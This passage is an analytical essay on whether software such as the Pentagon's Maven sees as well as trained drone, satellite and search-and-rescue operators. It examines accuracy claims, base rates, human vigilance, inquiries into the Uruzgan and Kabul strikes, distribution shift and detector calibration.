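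The comparison measures how many people it takes to move targets through the whole process: finding and identifying them, checking that they are lawful, ranking them, assigning them to a unit and firing. Much of that work doesn't involve looking at sensor data. CSIS quotes Cukor as saying in March 2026 that people used to spend about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent gathering it. Taken literally, those figures mean that the same staff could do 33 times as much analysis without any detector if they no longer had to gather data. A good part of the hundredfold difference may therefore come from putting the data in one place. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports an official's estimate that the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

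The comparison also leaves out misses and false alarms. The corps ended its exercises by firing at practice targets, whereas the Iraq cell faced an enemy who was trying to hide. The figure of 20 covers only the cell, not the crews who operate the sensors or the companies that maintain the software. Although the comparison is good evidence that software can shrink a headquarters, it is weak evidence that software can replace a sensor operator.

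The claims about the 2026 war with Iran concern speed. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), a book extract, cites an official at NGA, which develops Maven's detectors. The official said that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that large language models then raised it to 5,000. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

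Stanley's total averages 342 a day. That doesn't disprove the higher figures, because commanders may not have wanted to strike more targets or may have lacked the munitions. The starting point of "under 100" is harder to accept. The Verge describes the first day in Iran as nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, which suggests that American forces could strike more than 500 targets in a day long before Maven existed. A first-day total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and on targets that planners may have prepared months ahead. Manson herself told Hendrix that the pace was not necessarily due to AI.

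### Replace the operator

The argument for replacement usually starts with the amount of footage. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015) reported that the US Air Force was struggling to process nearly half a million hours of video a year from drones and other aircraft, equivalent to 57 cameras running nonstop. RAND counted 30 video analysts for each round-the-clock patrol, so watching all the footage would have taken about 1,700 people. That would have been expensive but possible, so the shortage of analysts for ordinary drone video in 2015 was partly a budget choice.

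Hiring more people is not a solution for sensors that cover wide areas. The technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Shelby Pierson, who used to direct analysis at NGA, concludes in *Sensing the Threat* that no workforce can keep pace unaided, however skilled. On this argument, even a mediocre detector is an improvement when no one would otherwise look at the recording.

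People also get tired, whereas software can be wrong at any hour but doesn't get worse towards the end of a shift. Cukor told Manson that the problem with war had always been the humans, whom he described as "materially corrupt, inefficient", adding that "they get tired". In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson gave the example of five people who stared at one drone feed all day and still missed a lot. They might miss someone like the person in the bushes in Somalia. People watching a single screen missed nothing in the British experiments that RAND cited, but those experiments used staged footage, and a night shift over an empty road is a harder test of attention.

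The argument for replacing the operator is strongest where the link to the vehicle fails, because no human can then see the picture and only software can interpret it. Ukrainian drones get round jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but Manson points out that this would not work for drones launched from ships to defend Taiwan. Ukraine also uses software to counter jamming. Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, describes operators who each guide several drones to the battle area, pick the targets and leave the final attack to software, which also takes over when jamming cuts the link. But Manson reports that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones that the United States was developing for a war over Taiwan, and that sea spray on a lens could make the software lose track of a ship.

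Finally, events may move too fast for a person. Work backed Maven because he expected future wars to move faster than people can think. If a missile launcher stays in the open for five minutes and a human review takes ten, even a perfect review comes too late. Pierson imagines Chinese forces detecting American movements across a whole region in near-real time while American commanders wait for one analyst after another to finish. General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps during its work for Ukraine, told Manson that adversaries would force the choice on the United States. He expects "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". This reasoning applies to moving targets and to enemies who do automate, but it is much weaker for a mine on the seabed, which stays in place.

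None of these arguments requires the software to be better than a trained operator who is awake, connected and not in a hurry. Supporters of replacement tend to think that armed forces should accept some errors now and improve the software through use. Cukor pushed units to use barely tested systems in real wars because he saw no other way to make them reliable or to teach people when to trust them. Manson also heard that American forces would accept more errors at sea, where a stray weapon lands in water, than in a city. Cukor has since urged caution, telling Manson, "Let's make sure that we know those flaws as we wield this technology."

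Some supporters have money at stake. Manson writes that Palantir was on its way out of the Pentagon when it won its first Maven contract. Amazon and Microsoft also supply the project. Manson saw a draft paper from 2017 in which Cukor wrote that the government should help venture capitalists make money from their investments. Some people accused him of favouring Palantir, which he denies. He never worked for the company, and Manson understands that no complaint against him was upheld. Companies also make money from having people watch the video. In 2015, when the Air Force was considering hiring more contractors to analyse its footage, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism identified ten companies central to American surveillance and targeting.

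### Assist the operator

American officials most often describe their position as assisting the operator. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote during the Iran war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", while AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a CSET report, opens by quoting him and recommends this kind of software for planning air missions and ammunition supply as well as for targeting.

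The case for assisting the operator is that software and people are good at different things. Software can count every vehicle in a thousand images without tiring, while a person can work out why the vehicles are there. Pierson compares this division of labour to radiology, where the most effective programs make a first pass over the scans and doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. Her rule is "Machines see first. Humans decide." She would make automatic detection the default and require analysts to justify scanning images by hand.

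Pierson considers the technology mature and blames institutions for slow adoption. She cites its use in logistics, farming and mapping, and in tracking Russian forces in Ukraine. The civilian examples are less persuasive than the military one because crops are not deliberately hidden. She accepts that identification gets harder as the categories get more specific. An analyst often only needs to tell a tank from a truck, but choosing a target may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, and enemies modify their equipment. She also wants the government to buy commercial imagery and analysis first. Vantor, a satellite-imagery company, provided the graphics for her paper, which carries a disclaimer that it endorses no company.

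How well people and software cover each other's weaknesses depends on what the person sees. Suppose a detector and an analyst each miss one truck in five, and their misses are unrelated. If both search the whole picture and report everything either one finds, together they miss only one truck in 25. If the analyst looks only at what the detector flags, together they miss at least one in five, however good the analyst is, because nobody checks where the detector found nothing. The analyst can still reject false alarms, which may be very useful. But Pierson's default is closer to the second arrangement, which saves the most labour and gives up most of the protection against misses.

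In one case from Maven, assistance worked as its supporters hope. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and told the developers, who improved it. The soldiers could notice this because they knew what the algorithm should have been finding. Someone who received only its reports might have taken the drop in detections to mean that there were fewer trucks.

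Responsibility is another argument for assistance. A commander who approves a strike remains answerable for it, and supporters told Manson that a digital system makes the decision easier to investigate, because every piece of data carries a tag and headquarters can trace what the officer saw. CSIS goes further and writes that the Maven Smart System can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its reason is that people can validate the labels, but it gives no error rates. Its description of the platform draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

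Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect faster work with fewer people, but they warn that officers may stop cross-checking information, assuming the software has already done so. Commanders may also come under pressure to shorten difficult judgements or assign fewer people to them. Confidence scores are often unreliable as warnings, since a classifier can report high confidence when it is wrong. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest better screens, training and certification for operators, and continual retesting. They also argue that speeding up a process rarely helps much unless the organisation changes who decides and who validates.

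The line between assisting operators and replacing them can be unclear. The 18th Airborne Corps used to have people at six points in its decision cycle. According to The Verge, Maven left them fully in charge of two, the decision to act and the act itself. People could still supervise data collection, but the software took over the other assessments. American policy permits this. Manson told Hendrix that officials often promise a "human in the loop", but that the wording of the written policy is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean supervision. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the Maven Smart System, which suggests targets for people to review, might start doing the targeting itself, and called that "a big deal".

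### Do not depend on the software

People who hold this view may still want the software switched on. They object to cases like the convoy commander's, in which nobody else has looked at the road. Several arguments support this view, and people who build or buy the software accept some of them.

One argument against depending on the software is that a label gives a commander very little information. "Truck" is correct whether the truck is carrying soldiers or a family. Arquilla, a defence analyst, draws on the physicist Roger Penrose to argue that a machine can become very good at calculation without acquiring moral judgement or a sense of context. James Mattis, a former defence secretary, has similarly said of whole campaigns that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy. An obvious weakness of the argument from context is that people misread context too. The crew and analysts watching Uruzgan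 in 2010 mistook ordinary villagers for fighters. The argument is therefore a better reason to distrust any single reading of a video than to prefer a human one.

Another argument concerns testing. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, calls algorithms brittle when they cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour the software, give the textbook case of a classifier that learned from winter or European scenes and then has to find tanks in a desert. Maven had the opposite problem in Ukraine. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that engineers generally lack tools to detect such failures automatically or to warn the operator when they are likely. Supporters reply that Maven's developers retrained it quickly. They could do so because people noticed that the algorithms were failing, and because the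 Americans knew what the Russian tanks looked like and could photograph them again. A drone crew that meets new camouflage may have none of these advantages.

The sceptics disagree most sharply with supporters of assistance about the human check. Arquilla calculates that American forces struck about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks of the Iran war, which leaves just under three minutes to consider each one, and he argues that people working at that pace defer to the software. One officer described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Arquilla's calculation assumes that one person considers every target in turn. Twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly an hour for each, and planners had presumably vetted many of the targets before the war. Arquilla also describes the military's longer-term goal as striking 1,000 targets an hour,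 whereas Probasco describes the Army's goal as 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Even that would mean a decision every 3.6 seconds, and making them carefully would take a lot of people.

A hurried check may do harm by making a decision look better supported than it is. The officer who approves a target can say the software found it, the developers can say an officer approved it, and both can blame whoever maintained the data. After a strike on a girls' school on the first day of the war, the historian Kevin Baker blamed both the people who failed to update a database and those who built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal.

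Outsiders also can do little to check the claims made for Maven. Kraus notes that its budget is classified and that it has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that people should look closely at the ties between Palantir's leaders and the Trump administration. A commander may have access to test results that the public does not, but a critic who sees only the numbers of users and targets has no reason to believe that the software is reliable.

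Humanitarian and religious bodies have concentrated on weapons rather than sensors. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict. The UN secretary-general calls fully autonomous weapons politically unacceptable and morally repugnant, and Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026 opposes lethal weapons that leave people out of the decision. These objections do not rule out a detector that helps a rescue team or even an analyst. They are relevant to sensor software when its detection is the main reason for a strike.

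Refusing to depend on software does not remove the risk of error either. Manson recalls the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. One map showed that the embassy had moved, but others did not. Somebody became worried and tried to telephone, but could not reach the right person in time. A connected system might have flagged the contradiction between the maps, but it might also have sent the wrong address to a bomber before anyone had time to question it.

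### Where the views disagree about facts

Part of this dispute is about values, such as how much risk to civilians a commander may accept to protect soldiers. Much of the rest depends on five questions that evidence can help answer.

The case for replacing operators who are present and alert depends on the software seeing as well as a trained operator, at least for particular sensors and tasks. The case for assisting operators requires less, because a detector that is worse than a person overall may still find things that the person overlooks.

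The sceptics have a much stronger case if the software fails without warning in conditions that seem ordinary than if people can foresee its failures. If everyone knows it fails in snow, for example, a commander can stop using it when snow falls.

When detections steer a drone, turning its camera towards a suspected truck may give it a better view and correct a mistake, but the camera no longer covers anything else.

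The case for assistance depends largely on whether a person who checks the software's output catches its errors. If people mostly agree with whatever the software shows them, assistance amounts to replacement with a person's formal approval added.

How reliable the software must be before commanders depend on it varies with the harm a miss or a false alarm would do and with the alternatives available. The same detector might be good enough for a search party with no other way to cover a mountain before dark, but not for a pilot deciding whether to fire.

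## Does the software see as well as a trained operator?

Few researchers have directly compared software with trained operators. Detectors and human watchkeepers are usually tested separately. In the most informative public comparison, from 2020, rescuers and software searched the same photographs for people. The software missed fewer people but raised far more false alarms.

### What a fair comparison needs

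People and software should search the same recording, for the same things, under the same time limit. Bastani and colleagues found pedestrians in overhead video easier to pick out across several frames than in one, so a test on still images puts people who are used to video at a disadvantage. A small screen can also disadvantage them. Airwars (2023), a group that investigates civilian deaths from air strikes, describes a 2015 strike in Ramadi, Iraq, that killed a child. The people watching the video thought they saw someone dragging "an unknown heavy object". Reviewers who replayed it on a 62-inch television saw a second, smaller person.

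Testers also have to know what was really there. Curators usually label images by eye, so their labels omit anyone they overlooked. If a detector finds such a person, the detection counts as a false alarm. Putting GPS trackers on the people or vehicles in the test avoids this problem.

The test should also contain a realistic mixture of objects. Suppose a drone's camera films 10,000 vehicles in a day, and 20 of them are the rocket launchers a commander wants to find. A detector reports 90 per cent of the launchers (its hit rate) and wrongly reports 2 per cent of the other vehicles (its false-alarm rate). It gives 18 true alerts (0.9 × 20) and about 200 false ones (0.02 × 9,980), so only about one alert in twelve is right.

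On a test collection in which half of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, the same detector would give 4,500 true alerts and 100 false ones, so 98 per cent of its alerts would be right. The only change is in the base rate, or how common the sought object is. For half of the alerts in the first example to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.18 per cent.

A single accuracy figure can hide all this. The detector in the first example classifies 98 per cent of the day's vehicles correctly, but a program that never reported a launcher would classify 99.8 per cent correctly.

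A detector whose alerts are right one time in twelve may still be useful if a person checks each one. At ten seconds per vehicle, checking the 218 alerts takes 36 minutes, whereas checking all 10,000 vehicles takes 28 hours. The detector would be useless to a commander who meant to fire on alerts without checking them. A human watcher with the same detection and false-alarm rates would be wrong just as often, so a fair test has to count people's false alarms as well.

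### How well people watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airmen were missing German submarines on their aircraft's radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known task, volunteers watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial and reported when it occasionally made a double step. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of experiments that followed. People reliably detect fewer signals as a watch goes on, and in Mackworth's experiments the decline was clear after the first half hour. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 per cent during 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

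Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Watchers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may see it as well as before but become more reluctant to report it when in doubt. They may also stop looking for a while. The distinction matters because a supervisor can tell a reluctant operator to report doubtful sightings, but an operator who can no longer see the difference needs relief. Experiments in the 1960s and 1970s mostly pointed to reluctance. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that the ability to tell signals from the background also fell in the great majority of them. Some researchers have recently disputed this, partly because people in these experiments raise so few false alarms that it is hard to separate reluctance from a loss of ability.

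How often targets appear also affects how well people detect them. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked at a row of six disks every two seconds and reported when one was slightly larger. The experimenters varied the share of rows with a larger disk from 2 to 36 per cent. When larger disks were more common, people detected a greater share of them but also raised more false alarms. A test with many targets is therefore likely to overstate the share an operator would detect when targets are rare.

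These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for some drone work. Most used brief signals, and the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection did not decline when the signal stayed in view. The decline is therefore probably a smaller problem when the target is a parked truck than when it is a man crossing a gap between two walls. In one experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline, and Mackworth found that a half-hour rest or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to concentrate had no effect. A team of three or four analysts can take turns watching the screen, so a fair test would compare the software with a team on a sensible rota.

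### What the inquiries found in Uruzgan and Kabul

The published findings on two fatal misidentifications from drone video contain little about eye fatigue. In Uruzgan in February 2010, an American drone crew mistook three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians for an insurgent convoy, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The crew tracked the vehicles for three and a half hours. The ground commander, seven miles away and unable to see them, relied on the crew's reports. Intercepted messages had described insurgents massing nearby, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Somebody spotted two children near the vehicles, but the crew still led the commander to believe that everyone in them was an armed insurgent.

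The Army investigation found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" evidence against an attack, and that the command posts had failed to analyse the situation properly. Type Investigations (2013) quotes General Robert Otto of the Air Force, whose separate inquiry found that the crew's poor communication had led to adolescents being labelled "military aged males". The helicopter crew that fired on the convoy stopped when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women and children were present.

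On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed three men and seven children. US personnel had followed a white Toyota for eight hours and judged it an imminent threat to the airport. Its driver was an aid worker collecting water. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Officials had treated the driver's careful loading of the car as suspicious, according to declassified documents that Airwars examined.

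According to Janes, the inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, told reporters that the error probably came in linking the original intelligence to a particular house and car. He did not question the intelligence itself. The watchers also failed to notice a child just before the strike, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). Trees and a courtyard overhang restricted the camera's view.

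Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team later claimed the ten people killed would have lived if Google's withdrawal had not delayed the project. A detector might have marked the child if enough of the child was visible, but its labels would not have shown whether the car was carrying water or explosives. In Uruzgan, the watchers had already seen children. A running count of them on the commander's screen might have stopped the strike, but distinguishing children from adults requires a better picture than many drones of that time supplied.

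Neither case gives an error rate for human operators. Investigators examined these strikes because they had killed civilians, and nobody has published a count of the correct judgements crews made in the same years.

### Maven's accuracy figures

The first public accuracy figures for Project Maven come from December 2017. Its software was marking people, cars and types of building in video from the ScanEagle, a small drone, at an undisclosed place in the Middle East. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time after a few days and about 80 per cent after just over a week. The team updated it six times in about eight days. They had trained it on thousands of hours of archived video, but the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals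 missing from some of that video.

These figures are hard to interpret. "Correctly" could mean that the software found 80 per cent of the objects, or that 80 per cent of its boxes had the right label. Kraus's statement that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong may refer to a different measure, place or version. The team also measured the improvement at the same location it was adjusting the software for. The report gives no score for analysts doing the same job.

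A better-known pair of figures compares soldiers with Maven. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, cites a February 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson, which reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, with a much lower figure for Maven in snow. Taken at face value, the figures mean that Maven failed about two and a half times as often as the soldiers.

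The comparison was probably not mainly about drone video, if it was at all. York refers to "various types of imaging data". *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of Manson's article, identifies the people as analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps and describes a system that combines satellite stills and video with radar and infrared. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the article's opening, in which soldiers of the corps study satellite images in 2020 after the software has scanned them and picked out a disused tank. Finding a stationary tank in a satellite photograph is a different problem from finding a moving one in video.

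The summaries don't give false alarms for either the soldiers or the software, or how long the soldiers had for each image. Speed matters because a slow soldier and a fast program would be useful for different jobs. The figures are good evidence that Maven's detectors were worse than soldiers at recognising tanks at the time of the test, but the Pentagon has since had more than two years to improve them. Public statements about Maven in 2026 concern how many targets it helped to strike, not how many of its detections were right. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, writes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

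### Rescuers and software on the same missions

Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues, at two universities in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, ran the fairest public test, described in *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS* (2020). Volunteers wearing GPS locators played lost hikers, children and hunters in rocky Mediterranean country, in the clothes and poses that rescuers would expect. A drone photographed each area from 50 metres up. Four of these missions produced 203 photographs, of which only 23 contained anyone, with 31 people to find in total.

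The 48 participants each searched two missions unaided and two with the software's suggestions on the screen. The table compares their unaided results with those of the software alone. The researchers reported the participants' hit rate and the share of their marks that were correct, which together give an approximate number of false alarms.

| | Rescuers, unaided | Software |
|---|---|---|
| People found | 66% | 90% (28 of 31) |
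| False alarms in 203 photographs | about 18 | 370 |
| Share of marks that were right | 53% | 7% |
| Time per photograph | about 29 seconds | under 1 second |

With only 31 people to find, the software's true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 97 per cent, but even 75 per cent is above the rescuers' average. Some of the people it found were very hard for humans to spot. One of them, found by only 12 per cent of unaided participants, was among the people whose black or white clothes blended with the shadows and stones. The three people the software missed included some who were partly hidden from view. One of the three was found by 44 per cent of unaided participants.

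The software found more people, but it also marked about ten times as many suspicious shapes as the average rescuer. Anyone can find more people by marking more shapes and accepting more false alarms. A fair comparison would raise the software's threshold until it gave the same 18 false alarms, then count the people it still found. Gotovac and colleagues do not report that number, so their experiment cannot show which was better at telling a person from a rock.

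Real searches have even lower base rates. The Croatian mountain rescue service can take more than 2,000 photographs in a day while looking for one person. At the rates in the table, the software would raise about 3,600 false alarms in those photographs and an unaided rescuer about 180. But one rescuer would need 16 hours to look through them all, and would probably become less accurate over that time. Dismissing the software's false alarms at three seconds each would take three hours, so it could be very valuable to a rescue team even though nearly all its alarms would be false.

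The rescuers varied widely in skill. Some found everyone quite quickly, while others spent a long time and found fewer than one in five people. Qualified specialists did much better than the average member. The researchers left extreme results out of the averages, partly because they suspected that some participants had not tried. The test therefore supports the claim that software finds more people than an average searcher on terrain like that in its training pictures, but not the claim that it outperforms a good searcher.

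The case for the software is stronger on speed. In *Psych-Occlusion*, Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2024) asked online workers to find a person in photographs taken by a drone from 10 to 90 metres away. Accuracy fell as distance increased and as obstacles hid more of the person. At 30 metres, a worker needed about 18 seconds to search 2,500 square metres, and the researchers estimate that a detector could do it in under a tenth of a second. At those speeds, searching a square kilometre would take a person about two hours and the software under 40 seconds.

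The workers were not trained operators, and they knew that every picture contained a person. They never had to decide that a hillside was empty, which is most of the work in a real search. Russell Bernal and colleagues cite earlier research in which people outperformed software at finding people from the air, so published results are mixed even on this task.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors have not solved the problem. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, found that 66 of the 103 test pictures in a modified release of the Croatian image collection were exact copies of training pictures. A detector can score well on such a test by memorizing the training pictures. They removed the duplicates and tested a standard detector, small enough to run on a drone, only on pictures of places that were not in its training data.

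The detector found 45 per cent of the people, with 0.87 false alarms per picture. With a lower threshold, it found 53 per cent, with 1.68 false alarms per picture. The 2020 software had found 90 per cent at a similar false-alarm rate. This difference suggests that a score from one set of missions may not carry over to another, but it does not show that the technology got worse, because the pictures and the detectors both differ. When a larger model on the ground re-examined the 16 most likely spots in each picture, the combined system found 54 per cent of the people, with 0.64 false alarms per picture.

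On thermal video, the same small detector found 54.5 per cent of the people, with 0.14 false alarms per frame. At 30 frames a second, that is about four false detections every second, although a tracker would combine many of them into a single alert. Again, nobody tested people on the same frames. In some datasets the targets are so small that it is also unclear how well people could detect them. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the field, mentions people as small as 2 to 20 pixels. By the Johnson criteria, a human observer could not reliably detect people at the lower end of that range.

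Venkat and Anjali also flew a drone over a trail. From 117 metres, a walking person was among the detector's 16 strongest detections in up to 92 per cent of frames. A person keeping still in earth-coloured clothes was among them in at most 7.5 per cent. This harder case is one of the most important, because an injured walker may well be lying still.

Software has done worse in actual searches than on the benchmarks. Venkat and Anjali describe work by Manzini and Murphy, who ran two programs on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad. One was a detector that had found 84 per cent of the people in the Croatian pictures. Neither program produced a useful lead, and the detector labelled bushes and rocks as people while missing members of the search party. In pictures from a police search over forest, fewer than 3.5 per cent of the detections from programs that look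 for anything unusual were right. Detectors can do even worse in the dark. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested detectors on real night photographs in *AegisBench*, the detectors found 2 of 759 people.

One system did very well in the field by combining thermal images in a way that a person watching ordinary video cannot. Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber flew a drone over woodland at about 35 metres and merged its images so that the leaves blurred and the warm bodies behind them stood out. In 17 field experiments the software found 38 of 42 hidden people and gave one false alert. The drone moved at only a metre a second and covered about 6 hectares in eight flights, and the method works only if people keep still and are warmer than the ground.

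Public evidence on sonar is much thinner. *Mine-JEPA* (2026) describes a shift from hand-designed measurements, such as the geometry of an echo and its shadow, to neural networks, which developers often train first on ordinary photographs because labelled sonar images are scarce. *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (2026) cites several studies on this pre-training and on making artificial variations of existing images. *Mine-JEPA* and similar projects classify small cut-out pictures of suspicious objects as mines or harmless shapes, so a good score does not show how many mines the software would miss in a survey of a whole harbour. No public test seems to have given trained sonar analysts and current software the same stretch of seabed, so nobody outside the navies can say which does better.

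### Which tasks favour software and which favour people

Software can clearly work longer and faster than human operators, so it is better at searching areas too large for the available people. But these advantages don't show that it would find more than an attentive operator watching a single road.

The answer is less certain for counting. A detector can process far more images than an analyst, but objects it misses or detects twice distort its count. Tests by Angelidis and colleagues showed that general vision-language models are still poor at counting.

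People are probably better than software at recognising rare types of object, because a specialist can learn a new missile launcher from a few photographs and a written description, while a conventional detector needs many labelled examples. Public tests comparing the two on the same drone video are lacking. The 84 and 60 per cent figures are for tanks, which are among the most common targets in military training data, and the gap could be larger for an unusual vehicle.

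Nobody has shown that operators or software are good at judging intent. People can draw on information from outside the picture, but in Uruzgan and Kabul it helped to mislead them. Civilian status is even harder to judge, because often nothing in the picture reveals it. Said's account of Kabul suggests that even perfect eyesight would not have prevented the main mistake. Operators keep these tasks for now mostly because no tested alternative exists.

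### A trial that would settle it

To test this, an independent body would need to record new video from the same vehicle and sensor and keep it from the software's developers. Everyone and everything that mattered in the scene would carry a tracker, including some people lying still or partly hidden. Trained operators would watch in normal shifts, with their usual screens and breaks, while the software processed the same feed. Targets would be about as rare as on a real mission. The testers would set the software's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms as the operators did, then compare how many targets each missed, by type of target and hour of the watch.

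Such a trial would need roughly 490 targets to distinguish reliably between hit rates of 90 and 84 per cent, or fewer if people and software tend to miss the same ones. At 20 targets a day, as in the rocket launcher example, that means more than three weeks of continuous video, and several crews would have to watch it for the result to apply to operators in general. Search teams could run a smaller trial if they only wanted to detect a large difference.

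Judging intent would need a separate test with actors. Some would bury dummy bombs while others cleared ditches with the same tools. Both the operators and the software would have to label each activity or mark the picture as too poor to judge. Some trials should include a false tip that an attack was imminent, since the watchers in Kabul were expecting an attack.

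## How does the software fail, and can the failures be foreseen?

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program was right only about 25 per cent of the time on this data, though its confidence was about 90 per cent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

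He gave few details. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test does not establish which change caused the failure. But it does show two separate faults, which are that the program recognised missiles badly and that its scores did not reflect this. The second fault is arguably worse, because a commander who saw a score of 25 per cent would look for other evidence.

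### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. If *x* is a picture and *y* is what it shows, the training data follow some joint distribution

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) · *P*(*y* | *x*),

and either factor can change. In the Air Force test *P*(*x*) changed. A missile seen from above is still a missile, but the program had probably trained on few or no pictures like that. Statisticians call this covariate shift. When *P*(*y* | *x*) changes, the same picture means something different. In one district a lorry under a tarpaulin may usually carry rockets, and in the next one hay. No detector can notice the second kind of change from the pictures alone, because the pictures are the same.

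A change of viewpoint does so much harm because a detector learns to rely on features that may not be visible from the new angle. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested detectors that can search for any object a user names. They had learned from photographs taken on the ground, and relied on features that aren't visible from overhead, such as the fronts of buildings. Adding "aerial view of" to the request did not help. One detector's score rose fifteenfold when the researchers gave it only the few classes present in each picture instead of all 80, so it was extracting useful features but attaching the wrong names to them. In a typical mistake shown in *DroneFINE* (2026), a detector labelled dumpsters seen from above as cars.

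### Calibration

A detector is calibrated when its confidence scores match how often it is right. To measure calibration, researchers sort detections into bins by score. If bin *b* holds a share *w* of all detections, with average score *s* and a fraction *π* of them correct, the calibration error is

*E* = Σ *w*_*b* · |*s*_*b* − *π*_*b*|.

Suppose a detector makes 100 detections. Sixty score about 0.9, and 45 of those (75 per cent) are right. Forty score about 0.5, and 20 of those (50 per cent) are right. The calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the share of detections in each group. Here it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points. If every score in the Air Force test was 0.9, the error there was 65 points.

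Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because the network learns to give high scores to whatever resembles its labelled examples, and those examples include no unfamiliar pictures. A well-calibrated model can also be inaccurate. If the program had scored every detection 0.25, it would have been perfectly calibrated but just as bad at finding missiles. Calibration also covers only the detections a model makes, so it leaves out any truck the model misses.

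### What has improved since 2021

Large vision models now cope much better with pictures unlike their training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six distortions, such as rebuilding a picture out of smaller pictures, and had 19 people and 58 models sort the results into 16 classes. The best model did far better than the best person on three distortions and about as well on the other three. A few years earlier, people did much better than models. One reason for the change is that models now train on huge collections from the web, which include blurred and noisy pictures, so those conditions are no longer unfamiliar.

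That result is encouraging but a long way from a drone's task. Each picture in the experiment showed one main object, and nobody had to find a truck four pixels wide. Aerial detectors have improved too, from a lower starting point. *LiG-DETR* (2026) reports an average precision of 29.1 out of 100 across several kinds of weather and light that were absent from the training pictures, against 24.1 for an established detector. (Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right.)

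Detectors can still fail badly when moved to a new sensor. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) moved detectors between collections of infrared pictures from different cameras. On one collection, 3 per cent of detections were wrong when the detector had trained on that collection, but in one case 76 per cent were wrong when it had trained on another. The direction of the move also mattered. Detectors trained on several greyscale collections were nearly useless on one other collection, while a detector trained on that one did considerably better on some of the greyscale collections.

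### Small objects, bad weather and worn sensors

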